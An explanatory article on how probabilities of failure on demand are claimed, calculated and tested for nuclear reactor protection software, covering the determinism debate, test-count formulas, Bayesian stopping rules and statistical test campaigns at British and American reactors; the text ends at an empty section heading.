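# Quantitative Reliability Claims for Nuclear Protection Software and Their Limits

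## What does a software failure probability of one in ten thousand mean?

A reactor protection system detects dangerous conditions in a nuclear power station and shuts the reactor down or starts safety equipment. In many stations, this system now runs partly on software. According to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000), the primary protection system at Sizewell B, on the east coast of England, contains about 100,000 lines of code and has a much simpler hard-wired backup. Before such a system goes into service, the station's operator must produce a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For protection software, the safety case usually includes a probability of failure on demand (pfd), usually between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Engineers support this figure with statistical tests, service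 records and expert judgement. How well such evidence supports the figure has been disputed for more than thirty years.

### Per demand and per hour

*Safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), lists the parts of a safety system that must all work. These are the instruments that measure plant parameters and send a signal when one passes a pre-set limit, the equipment that carries out the action, and services such as power and cooling on which both depend. If a coolant pump stops, for instance, the instruments register the falling flow, the logic compares it with the limit, and a signal releases the control rods into the core. None of these parts plays a role in normal operation. ONR compares them to a net under a tightrope walker, who could carry on as before if the net were removed.

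The system therefore spends nearly all its time on standby, and its value depends on how it responds on the rare occasions when plant conditions require it to act. Each such occasion is called a demand. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the probability that the system fails to act correctly on a demand drawn at random from those it will meet. A pfd of 1 in 10,000, also written 10⁻⁴, means that in a very long series of demands drawn this way, the system would fail to respond correctly to about one in every 10,000.

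A control system adjusts the plant continuously and can fail at any moment, so engineers rate it by dangerous failures per hour or per year rather than per demand. Its failure may also place a demand on the protection system. An hourly rate would be a poor measure for a protection system because it would combine how reliable the system is with how often pumps, valves and operators place demands on it. The same protection system would fail twice as often per year in a station with twice as many demands of the same kinds.

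Failure probabilities per demand and failure rates per hour look more different than they are. Littlewood compares the requirement for the Sizewell B primary system, 10⁻³ per demand, with one for aircraft flight control, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The two numbers differ by a factor of a million. But if the reactor produces one demand a year, 10⁻³ per demand is one failure in 1,000 years, or roughly 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is about a hundred times the flight control figure.

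### From a pfd to an accident frequency

Safety cases need the number because they have to estimate how often an accident could happen. Suppose a plant fault that would damage the reactor if nothing intervened occurs once in 100 years, and the protection system has a pfd of 1 in 10,000. Then:

frequency of the unprotected fault = 1/100 per year × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000 per year

Designers also work back from a tolerable accident frequency to the pfd they need. ONR's inspectors start from an imaginary plant with no protection, ask how often each fault would occur and how much radiation it would release, and divide the tolerable frequency by the fault's frequency to get the pfd. For accidents that could give someone outside the site a dose above one sievert, enough to cause radiation sickness, the target for a single type of accident is once in ten million years. A fault that occurs once in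 100 years then requires a combined pfd of 10⁻⁵. ONR credits no single computer-based safety system with a pfd below 10⁻⁴, so a designer in Britain has to add a second system of a different kind.

The result is only as accurate as the fault frequency used to calculate it. ONR warns its inspectors about "salami slicing", which means dividing one significant fault in a safety case into many small ones until each looks negligible. If ten different breakdowns each occur once in 1,000 years and all need the same protective action, together they make one demand per century, and the calculation has to use that total.

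A full probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) models the whole station this way, combining the frequencies of faults and the failure probabilities of safety systems into an estimate of accident risk. For example, it would add the one-in-a-million-years result above to the results for a pipe break, a loss of grid power and every other fault on the list.

### Faults, failures and the mix of demands

In software engineering, a fault is a defect in the design or code, such as a line that compares a temperature in Celsius with a limit in Fahrenheit. A failure is the wrong behaviour that occurs when an input triggers the fault, such as sending no shutdown signal when the temperature passes the limit. A program can contain a fault for decades without failing if the triggering input never occurs.

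A systematic failure results from a design fault and recurs whenever the same triggering conditions do. If four identical channels run a program with the wrong temperature limit, all four will miss the same overheating event every time it occurs. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a common position of regulators and technical bodies from nine countries, adds that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like can remove such a failure, so replacing a unit with an identical one does not help. Because redundant channels running the same software share its faults, some PSA models assume that any software failure disables all of them. A research report for ONR classes this assumption as conservative and encourages modellers to improve on it.

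Whether software fails depends on its input, so its pfd depends on which inputs it receives. The operational profile lists the kinds of demand a system meets in service and how often each occurs. For example, 90% of demands might be losses of coolant flow and 10% slow rises in pressure. The pfd is the average probability of failure across the kinds of demand, each weighted by its share of the total. At a station with this profile, software that handles every loss of flow correctly but misses one slow pressure rise in 1,000 has a pfd of 0.1 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. At a station where half the demands are slow pressure rises, the same software has a pfd of 1 in 2,000. Littlewood points out that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment.

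### The true value, the bound and the best estimate

When a document gives the pfd of some software as 10⁻⁴, the figure can stand for any of three things.

The figure may refer to the true pfd, the proportion of demands on which the system would fail if demands continued forever. Nobody can observe this proportion directly, and it may be zero if no demand that the plant can produce triggers a fault. One station's history is weak evidence of its value. With one demand a year for sixty years, a system whose true pfd is 1 in 10,000 has a 99.4% chance of no failures, and a system ten times worse has a 94% chance.

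In licensing, the figure is more often an upper bound held with a stated confidence. Supporting a bound of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. A system with a failure probability of exactly 10⁻⁴ would pass all of them 1% of the time, and a worse system would do so less often. Unless otherwise stated, the figures in ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the regulator's guide to this kind of equipment, are conservative, with 95 to 99% confidence.

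The third possibility is a best estimate, which in ONR's usage means a figure at 50% confidence, so a system exactly at that value would pass the test half the time. PSA normally uses best estimates because it is meant to give a realistic picture of the whole plant. Adding up several hundred deliberately pessimistic figures would overstate the total and could misrank the faults. A separate, conservative analysis checks that the plant can withstand the faults that might reasonably occur in its lifetime.

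The gap between the bound and the best estimate is large, and it comes only from the choice of confidence level. The same failure-free test run that supports 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence supports about 1 in 66,000 at 50%. For the once-a-century fault, the conservative figure gives at most one unprotected fault in a million years, and the best estimate gives one in 6.6 million. A run just long enough for a best estimate of 1 in 10,000 (ONR puts it at about 7,000 tests) supports only about 1 in 1,500 at 99% confidence. So a figure of 10⁻⁴ in a PSA and the same figure in a licensing claim may not rest on the same evidence. ONR's guidance accepts that an operator may, in particular circumstances, enter a best estimate below 10⁻⁴ in the PSA while the high-confidence claim for the same system stays at 10⁻⁴ or above.

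Even a 99% confidence bound is easy to misread. The confidence level describes how the test would turn out for a system of a given quality. To work out the chance that this particular system meets the bound, one also needs to know how plausible that was before the test. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, instead explains 99% confidence as a better than 99-in-100 chance that the software has the property in question, as many engineers would.

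Bayesian reasoning makes that extra ingredient explicit. It starts with a probability for a claim, called the prior, and revises it using evidence to get the posterior. For example, an assessor might think a system's pfd is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, a prior of 50% for each. If the system then handles 1,000 demands without a failure, the posterior for 1 in 10,000 is 71%.

The prior can matter a great deal. An assessor who has seen a badly run project might give only a 1% chance that the software is free of faults, and a 99% chance that its pfd is just worse than the bound. The software then passes a test at 99% confidence. Fault-free software was certain to pass, and the bad software had a 1% chance of passing, so the two explanations are now about equally likely, and the assessor's posterior that the claim is true is about 50%. An assessor with a more favourable prior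 could correctly reach a posterior well above 99% from the same test, at the same 99% confidence level.

### Where 1 in 10,000 falls among the safety integrity levels

Engineers outside the nuclear industry grade safety functions with IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general functional safety standard. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with one band of failure probabilities for functions that act on demand and another for functions that run continuously or very often. According to the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs, the on-demand bands apply to functions needed no more than once a year. The software company itemis lists all the bands as follows.

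| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to just under 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to just under 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to just under 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to just under 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to just under 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to just under 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to just under 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to just under 10⁻⁸ |

The hourly figures are the on-demand figures divided by 10,000, which ONR also uses as a round number for the 8,760 hours in a year. The two columns are therefore equivalent at one demand a year.

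A pfd of 10⁻⁴ is the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, and it falls in SIL 3 by the inequality signs in the definitions. ONR nevertheless expects an operator who claims 10⁻⁴ for a computer-based system to use a SIL 4 system. This stricter reading is consistent with treating the claim as an upper bound. If the evidence shows that the pfd is no worse than 10⁻⁴, the true value should be lower, in the SIL 4 range or better.

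However, as Ladkin points out, IEC 61508 sets no such numerical bands for software. The numbers concern random hardware failures, and the standard classes software failures as systematic. For software, each level instead has requirements for how developers specify, write and check the program. itemis goes further and holds that nobody can meaningfully assess systematic faults in terms of probability. ONR wants the case for software to rest mainly on the quality of the engineering, with statistics in support, but it still accepts a pfd for the complete system, including the code. If itemis is right, the software part of that pfd is meaningless, and so is the one-in-a-million-years figure that depends on it.

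## Can software that always behaves the same way fail at random?

Many engineers who build critical software share itemis's doubt about putting probabilities on systematic faults. Hardware fails because it ages and because no two copies are quite alike. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) points out that software has no corrosion, fatigue, fungus or manufacturing variation. A thirty-year-old copy of a program is therefore identical to a new one.

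Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) explain in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software* that engineers call software deterministic when each statement turns one state of the memory into exactly one other state. If a variable x is 6 and the program adds 1 to it, x becomes 7 and nothing else changes. The starting contents of the memory and the sequence of inputs therefore determine everything the program does. On this view, the program's response to every possible demand was fixed when the programmers finished the code, so a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 looks meaningless.

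In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Tudor (2015) argued that software either works in its context of use or does not. He wrote that an unpredictable environment shows only that the world is messy. He wanted software reliability removed from IEC 61508 and blamed it for costing taxpayers money and holding back the British nuclear industry, though he gave no figures.

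The other side accepts that software is deterministic. In the message Tudor was answering, Littlewood agreed that software failures are systematic. He thought the uncertainty came from the inputs, because nobody knows when the program will next receive one that makes it fail.

### A fault that misses one demand in 10,000

Suppose that 99.9% of the demands on a protection system are ordinary and 0.1% are of a rare kind, C, in which the pressure falls slowly while one sensor is out for maintenance. The software handles every ordinary demand correctly. It also contains a fault that makes it miss a C demand if the pressure falls at a speed within a certain narrow range, which happens in one C demand out of ten. Then:

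pfd = 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Nothing in the program is random. It misses every C demand in the narrow range, and its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the share of all demands that are C demands in that range.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the general form of the pfd. For each possible input d, a function Corr(d) equals 1 if the program's output is correct and 0 if it is not, and Pr(d) is the probability that d is the next input. The pfd is the sum, over all possible inputs, of Pr(d) × (1 − Corr(d)). Corr depends only on d, which is how the model represents the systematic nature of software failures. The pfd can still lie between 0 and 1 because of Pr. Similarly, if balls are drawn from an urn and put back each time, the chance of drawing a black one can be 1 in 10,000 even though no ball ever changes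 colour.

Tudor's answer, that software either works or does not, is too coarse for a safety case. Suppose a second program has only one fault, which makes it miss every loss of coolant flow. Neither program works in his sense, but at a station where 90% of demands are losses of flow, the second would miss nine demands in ten and the first only one in 10,000.

Because the pfd depends on the mix of demands, a PSA cannot use a single figure for every accident. *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems* (2013), which Brookhaven National Laboratory wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives each accident scenario its own operational profile and so its own failure probability. In a scenario that always produces a C demand, the example system's pfd is 1 in 10, a thousand times the overall average.

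### Uncertainty about the demands and about the faults

The fault is known in the example, but an assessor never has this knowledge. An engineer who knew about the fault would repair it and would not need to calculate how often it mattered. So the assessor is uncertain about which demands will come and where the faults are, if there are any.

Littlewood distinguishes aleatory uncertainty, which lies in the failure process itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about whether a claim about the system is true. A complete list of faults would remove the epistemic uncertainty and give the exact probability of failure on demand (pfd). The aleatory uncertainty would remain because the next demand would still be unknown.

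In 2008 the NRC asked Brookhaven to bring together specialists in software reliability and PSA to agree on what the laboratory called a "philosophical basis" for including software failures in PSA models. According to the NRC, the panel described software failure as "basically a deterministic process" that people model with probabilities because they do not know all the variables. The panel also agreed that software fails, that its failures can be treated probabilistically, and that software failure rates and probabilities are meaningful and can be included in reliability models. In *A Review of Software-Induced Failure Experience*, Chu, Martinez-Guridi and colleagues support the claim that software fails with examples from commercial nuclear stations.

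The panel attributed the uncertainty to incomplete knowledge, whereas Littlewood regards uncertainty about future inputs as inherent. The disagreement makes little difference to a safety case. A tossed coin also obeys the laws of mechanics, and people can use a probability of one half without settling whether it reflects chance or ignorance.

Ladkin and colleagues add that a deterministic process can be unpredictable even to someone who has the code. A pseudo-random number generator always returns the same number for the same input, but with a good one, the only practical way to find that number is to run it. Real processors also do not always produce the same result, because of hardware faults, temperature or humidity. These points refute the claim that determinism rules out uncertainty, but establishing a pfd requires further conditions, because something can be unpredictable without happening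 at any steady frequency.

### When demands count as independent trials

The usual model treats demands like tosses of a biased coin. Each demand either succeeds or fails, the probability of failure, p, is the same every time, and earlier results make no difference. Statisticians call this a Bernoulli process. The probability that the first failure comes on demand number k is (1 − p)^(k−1) × p, and the average wait for a failure is 1/p demands, or 10,000 in the example. After 9,000 successful demands, the average further wait is still 10,000.

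Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, a reply to Daniels and Tudor, insists that anyone using the model must first say what a trial is. It needs a defined starting state, a triggering input and an outcome. For a protection system, the model requires that:

- the system starts every demand in the same state, or in states that do not differ in any way that affects its response;
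- nothing it stores during one demand affects the next;
- the software and the hardware it runs on stay the same;
- each demand is an independent draw from the same operational profile.

The third condition is easier to meet because software does not wear out, a fact the critics hold against the model. Unlike a corroding valve, unchanged code does not become more likely to fail as it ages.

Stored data can break the first two conditions. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that adds 1 to a counter each time it runs. The counter can hold numbers up to 65,535, so the program works 65,535 times. On the next run, the counter returns to zero and the program gives a wrong output. By the usual calculation, 65,535 successes would support a pfd of 1 in 10,000 at better than 99% confidence, even though the next demand would be certain to fail.

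Ladkin replies that such runs are not Bernoulli trials, because the result of each depends on how many came before. If the system clears its memory before every demand, the counter never gets near its limit and the fault does no harm.

The pfd is still defined in the counter example. In the long run, the program fails once in 65,536 runs, so the claim of 1 in 10,000 is true on average. But because the failures come at regular intervals, the average does not help predict whether the next demand will fail, and a test record without failures cannot be interpreted in the usual way.

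Software can store data within a single demand and still meet the requirement that its output depend only on its input. For example, a system that reacts to a rapid rise in temperature has to store several readings to detect the rise. Ladkin and Littlewood treat the whole sequence of readings since the last reset as one input, so the requirement still holds. They say that many reactor protection systems fit the model because they respond over a short period and then return to their initial state.

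Resetting the software after each demand may not be enough, however, because months can pass before the next demand, and by then the software may no longer be in its starting state. According to *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, it may have hung unnoticed or be in the middle of a computation that it cannot interrupt.

Software can also fail just because it has been running for a long time. Suppose it counts the milliseconds since its last restart in a 32-bit number, which overflows after about 50 days. Testers who restart the system before each test will never see the overflow, but it will happen at a station that restarts the system only when it refuels the reactor, every 12 or 18 months. Daniels and Tudor similarly say that running a million copies for an hour each does not show that one copy will run for two hours.

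Engineers can restart the system in service often enough to match the tests, or they can treat its internal state as part of the demand. NRC's definition of software failure already counts the system's internal state as part of what triggers a fault. Under the second approach, the pfd is an average over internal states as well as plant conditions, so testers have to sample both.

For some software neither remedy is practical. Ladkin considers an operating system that runs for long periods. Its chance of failing is close to 0 a few microseconds after start-up and close to 1 a few microseconds before an inevitable crash. He suggests treating everything from start-up to shutdown as one trial, but each session has a sequence of inputs that will probably never occur again. The Linux operating system also deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up as a source of random numbers,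 so one session can affect the next. He concludes that proving an operating system's reliability this way is nearly infeasible. He seems to ask for more than necessary in requiring the same inputs to recur exactly, since a random sample can support conclusions about cases outside it. But past sessions would still have to be a fair sample of future ones, which is hard to show.

Daniels and Tudor also describe a program that cannot handle 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failing and then fail on 29 February 2020. Ladkin answers that the date is an input to this program. The observed dates all lie in the past, so they are not a random sample of future dates. If testers set the clock to a random day in the four-year cycle before each test, about 31 of the 46,000 tests needed to claim a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence would fall on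 29 February and reveal the fault.

This works only if the testers know that the date matters. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. Daniels and Tudor are right that it is very difficult to find every such dependency.

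The third condition fails whenever someone changes the program. A corrected version is a different program with its own pfd, and Daniels and Tudor would restart the test unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier results.

### Undefined or hard to estimate

Software's determinism and lack of wear do not make the pfd undefined for a system that meets the conditions. Daniels and Tudor themselves accept that a constant probability might be warranted for a simple software interlock that stores no data. Ladkin agrees that nobody should take a test count from IEC 61508 and assume that it applies to their software. They still disagree about how many real systems meet the conditions.

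A primary protection system with 100,000 lines of code is much more complex than a simple interlock, so the operator cannot assume that past demands don't affect its behaviour. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, it is an extensive task to establish that a real program on real hardware is deterministic and carries nothing over from one demand to the next.

Critics also argue that defects cluster. Daniels and Tudor cite a study of a numerical library in which about 80% of the components had no known defect. Someone who finds one fault in a component should therefore expect more there. This affects what an assessor should believe after a failure, but the pfd stays the same unless the program is changed.

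IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, while Daniels and Tudor cite the aviation software standard DO-178C as rejecting such techniques. However, the sentence they quote, that the available methods did not give results in which confidence could be placed, is about predicting reliability from development data, such as the rate at which developers find defects, rather than from random tests of a finished system. Littlewood suspected that the wording reflected a practical worry that measurement was possible but would fall far short of the figures aviation needs.

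IEC 61513, the nuclear industry's standard for instrumentation and control systems, describes software reliability as usually a qualitative measure, which allows for a number where the evidence supports one.

The NRC treats software reliability as a question of evidence. It expected a digital protection system to be at least as reliable as the analogue one it replaced, with a probability of failure on demand of around 1 in 100,000. Automated testing could in principle demonstrate this, but confirming that the test demands matched the real ones would be difficult, and Brookhaven National Laboratory knew of no study that had demonstrated such a low figure. The laboratory still chose statistical testing as one of two methods to develop further. In *A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Software Reliability* (2016), it applied the method to a control system at a research reactor in Idaho.

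## How many failure-free tests does a reliability claim need?

In statistical testing, a tester draws demands at random from the operational profile, feeds them to the system and checks each response. If the system meets the conditions for independent trials, a short formula gives the number of tests it must pass without a failure to support a reliability claim.

### The formula

Let p be the system's pfd. The system handles one test correctly with probability 1 − p, two in a row with probability (1 − p)², and n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A system with a pfd of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of passing 10,000 tests in a row, so 10,000 successes are weak evidence that a system is better than that. The tester has to lengthen the run until a system exactly at the bound would pass only rarely. At 99% confidence, "rarely" means 1% of the time. With C for the confidence level:

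(1 − p)^n = 1 − C

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(1 − C)

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a pfd of 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence, this is −4.60517 ÷ −0.000100005, or 46,049.4, which the tester rounds up to 46,050.

| Claimed pfd | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,315 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

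The entries for 1 in 10,000 agree with the rounded figures in ONR's guide.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n is about 4.6/p at 99% confidence, 3/p at 95% and 0.7/p at 50%. Raising the confidence therefore takes few extra tests compared with lowering the pfd. For a claim of 1 in 1,000, going from 99% to 99.9% confidence takes about 2,300 more tests, and going on to 99.99% takes another 2,300. A pfd ten times lower takes ten times as many tests at the same confidence. *Statistical reliability assessment of software-based systems* (Korhonen, Pulkkinen and Haapanen, 1997), a study for the Finnish regulator, quotes a national requirement that a reactor shutdown fail less than once in 100,000 demands "with a good confidence". Supporting that at 99% confidence by testing alone would take 460,515 tests without a failure.

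The formula does not determine the confidence level C, so someone must choose it. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), written for the European Space Agency, recommends that the customer and supplier agree on the level before testing starts. Otherwise a supplier could claim any pfd after a few tests by quoting a low enough confidence. For example, 100 failure-free tests support a pfd of 1 in 10,000 at 1% confidence.

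### The Bayesian estimate

A Bayesian assessor also has to choose a prior for the pfd. The simplest one treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n tests without a failure, the assessor multiplies the weight of each value p by (1 − p)^n, the chance that a system with that pfd would have passed. High values lose nearly all their weight. The average of what remains is the expected pfd:

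∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. After 46,050 successes the expected pfd is 1 in 46,052. If the system has failed r times in n tests, the same calculation gives (r + 1)/(n + 2).

This prior, often called an "ignorance" prior, is quite pessimistic about a protection system. Under it, the expected pfd before any tests is 1/2, and there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000. An assessor with good evidence about how the software was built could justify a more favourable prior and ask for fewer tests.

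With the uniform prior, the Bayesian approach requires 4,602 failure-free tests to reach a 99% probability that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. This is one fewer than the classical formula requires for 99% confidence. However, only the Bayesian 99% is the probability that this system meets the requirement.

Strigini and Littlewood illustrate the difference with two components that must both have a pfd of 1 in 10,000 or better. A competent team wrote the first, which is small and simple. The second is large and comes from a company known for poor work. At a given confidence level, the classical formula requires the same number of tests for both, although most people would want more evidence about the second. A Bayesian assessor would give the second a worse prior and so require more tests of it.

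The Bayesian result also gives the probability of failure in future service. With the uniform prior, a system that has passed n tests will handle the next s demands correctly with probability (n + 1)/(n + s + 1). After 46,050 successes, the chance of at least one failure in sixty demands, which is one a year over a sixty-year station life, is about 1 in 770. A classical bound gives no such probability because it doesn't assign probabilities to the possible values of the system's failure probability.

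Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, consider it dangerously misleading to treat a bound of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence as the true pfd, because the remaining 1% of the probability covers everything from 1 in 1,000 up to certain failure. With their own uniform prior, however, treating the bound as the true value is pessimistic. It gives a 37% chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands, while the full Bayesian calculation gives 82%. The 4,603 failure-free tests behind the bound also strongly rule out the worst values, since a system with a pfd of 1 in 500 would pass them all only about once in 10,000 attempts. The danger is therefore mainly for an assessor who was almost certain beforehand that the system was bad.

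### When a test fails

The simple calculation applies only if no test fails. No regulator would license protection software with a known fault, and ONR requires the operator to correct any failure found in dynamic testing and retest the revised version. In principle, the tester could instead leave the fault in place and run a longer test. A system that fails exactly 1 in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of failing no more than once in 6,636 demands, so 6,635 successes and one failure support the same claim as 4,603 successes with no failures.

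Successes recorded before a fault is fixed should not count towards the required total, because they belong to a different program and the repair may have introduced a new fault that they could not have revealed. Keeping them and running only the remaining tests also ignores the failures. Suppose the true pfd is 1 in 100 and none of the repairs does any good. The tester would still collect 4,603 successes after about 4,650 demands, despite some 46 failures, and would then claim a pfd ten times better than the true one.

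The computer scientist David Parnas and his co-authors proposed a stricter rule, under which the count of failure-free tests restarts from zero after every repair. Littlewood and Wright came across the same idea in discussions about a reactor's primary protection system, where the regulator considered it conservative because it gave no credit for successes before the failure. They object that the rule also ignores the failure. A program that fails its very first test must then pass the same number of tests as one that nobody has tested, although the early failure suggests poor work or an over-complicated design. A tester who keeps restarting will also pass eventually. With a pfd of exactly 1 in 1,000 and repairs that change nothing, this would take about 100 attempts on average, or some 99,000 demands in all.

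Littlewood and Wright therefore propose two stopping rules, which fix in advance how many further successes the system needs after each failure. Both start from the uniform prior and count every demand since testing began, including the failures.

The first keeps the original requirement, a 99% probability that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. The total number of demands must then reach 6,635 if the system has failed once, 8,402 if it has failed twice, and 10,041 if it has failed three times. The timing of a failure doesn't change the total, but it affects how much testing is left. After a failure on the first demand, the repaired system needs 6,634 more successes. After a failure on the last of the 4,602 planned demands, it needs 2,033.

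The second rule changes the requirement to a prediction, for example a 99% probability that the system will handle the next 46 demands correctly. Littlewood and Wright chose 46 because this requirement also takes 4,602 successes if there are no failures. One failure raises the total to 9,229 and two raise it to 13,855, roughly because the expected pfd is (r + 1)/(n + 2). The first failure doubles the numerator, so the denominator has to double as well. Predictions over a longer period require even more tests after a failure. If the requirement covers the next 1,000 demands (with a probability of 82%, again to match the 4,602), one failure raises the total to 9,681.

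Suppose the claim is 1 in 1,000, the system fails on the 1,200th demand, and the repaired version fails again 2,500 demands later. The table gives the number of successes the tester then needs under each approach.

| Stage | Start again from zero | Rule based on a pfd bound | Rule based on a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 4,603 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| After the first failure | 4,603 | 5,435 | 8,029 |
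| After the second failure | 4,603 | 4,702 | 10,155 |

Littlewood and Wright prefer the prediction rule for safety-critical systems because a failure always makes the next test longer than the last. According to Korhonen and colleagues, Sizewell B's assessors used this rule for the station's protection system.

Both rules assume that repairs leave the pfd unchanged. Littlewood and Wright accept that this looks harsh, since the tester has just removed a fault, but reply that the effects of faults on reliability vary by several orders of magnitude, so removing one may achieve very little. A fault that shows up within 1,200 demands probably has one of the larger effects, so the assumption is likely to be pessimistic when the repair works. A bad repair could make the system much less reliable than before, and the assumption would then be optimistic. Littlewood and Wright do not model this case.

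This gap matters much more for the first rule. If the failure comes on demand 4,602, the repaired program needs to pass just 2,033 tests. Those tests alone support a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 with only 87% confidence, so the 99% claim also depends on thousands of tests of the program before its repair. Under the prediction rule, the repaired program has to pass at least 4,627 tests, so an assessor who distrusts the repair can ignore all the earlier tests and still have 99% confidence.

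Korhonen and colleagues sketch a middle course that models the effect of repairs. The pfd may jump up or down with equal probability after each repair, and earlier results count only to the extent that the old and new values are related. In their example, the system fails after 1,000 demands, again after another 1,500 and again after another 2,000, and then handles 400 correctly. The expected pfd is then about 1 in 1,800, with a 5% chance that the true value is worse than 1 in 500. They warn that such results may depend strongly on the assessor's assumptions about repairs, which are hard to justify with data.

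Before testing begins, testers have to decide what counts as a failure and in what order to run the tests. If the software correctly follows a wrong specification, Korhonen and colleagues would probably count that as a failure, because it casts doubt on the development process. Testers often find it convenient to group the tests by type, for example running all the pipe breaks and then all the pump failures. If they do, they cannot stop at the first failure, because it might not have come first in a random order. They have to finish the whole batch and apply the stopping rule to the totals. One failure in a batch of 4,602 then requires 2,033 more tests under the first rule and 4,627 more under the second.

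### Testing the components separately

The formula treats the system as a single unit, but the complete system may not be available for testing. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, note that at both Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C, testers could get the hardware for only one component. They work out what failure-free tests of separate components can show about the software of the complete system.

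Suppose a protection system has three channels and shuts the reactor down if at least two of them call for it. A tester runs 1,000 demands on each channel without a failure. If all three channels run the same software, they share its faults, so a test of any channel counts as a test of the system. The 3,000 tests then support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the pfd is no more than about 1 in 1,000, however they are split between the channels.

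If the channels run different software, the assessor has to allow for the worst case. Suppose channels 1 and 2 share a fault that makes them miss the same demands, a proportion q of the total, and channel 3 is perfect. The system then has a pfd of q. Channels 1 and 2 each pass their tests with probability (1 − q)^1000, so the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − q)^2000, and the tests of channel 3 contribute nothing. The bound is about 1 in 670, and matching 3,000 tests of the whole system would take 4,500 tests split evenly among the channels. If the tester had run 2,800 tests on one channel and 100 on each of the others, only 200 would count in the worst case, and the bound would be 1 in 67.

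Similarly, in the general method, the analyst lists the smallest groups of components whose joint failure would defeat the system, adds up the tests within each group, and uses the smallest total as n in the formula. The result is conservative because it assigns the whole failure probability to the least-tested group and does not assume that components fail independently. Bishop and Povyakalo prove that no other distribution of the failure probability gives a higher bound.

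The best way to divide the tests among components depends on how the components are connected. If one component feeds a pair, either of which can do the job, the system fails when the first component fails or when both of the pair do. With 3,000 tests in total, giving 1,500 to the first and 750 to each of the others supports a failure probability of 1 in 500 at 95% confidence, while an even split supports only about 1 in 330. If one component can shut the reactor down alone, and the alternative route needs two others to work together, all 3,000 tests should go to the first. The other two then need no statistical tests for this purpose, and the bound is as good as one from 3,000 tests of the whole system.

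The bound for the voting system is worse when the channels run different software, although engineers use different software to avoid shared faults. The calculation uses the worst case because it includes no evidence about how often different programs fail together, so the worse bound does not mean that such a system is less reliable. Bishop and Povyakalo say that a limit on the share of common failures would lower the bound, but that justifying one would take further research.

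The tests of each component also have to meet the usual conditions for independent trials. Replaying the same 1,000 demands on three identical channels gives only 1,000 independent results, because the second and third channels repeat what the first one did. The oracle, which decides whether a response was correct, has to catch every failure. The bound covers only software, so the analyst has to add hardware failures separately.

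The assumption that seems hardest to check is that the system fails only when its components do. A fault in how channels exchange data, or in the timing between them, may appear only when they run together, so tests of a single channel would miss it. ONR expects the tested system to have the same configuration as the one in service, and an operator who tests a multi-channel system in any other configuration has to justify it.

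## How has reactor protection software been tested statistically, and with what results?

In the best-known statistical test of reactor protection software, engineers ran Sizewell B's primary protection system through 5,000 simulated demands in the 1990s. EDF Energy, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, later described a much smaller test at its Dungeness B station, and two American laboratories have run 10,000 test cases on a control system at a research reactor in Idaho. EDF also planned 50,000 tests for Hinkley Point C, the station it is building in Somerset. The table shows the probability of failure on demand (pfd) that each number of tests supports at 99% confidence if none of them counts as a failure.

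| System | Tests | Supported pfd |
|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B primary protection system | 5,000 | 1 in 1,090 |
| Dungeness B data processing and control system | 395 | 1 in 86 |
| Advanced Test Reactor loop control system | 10,000 | 1 in 2,170 |
| Hinkley Point C protection system (planned) | 50,000 | 1 in 10,860 |

### How a test campaign works

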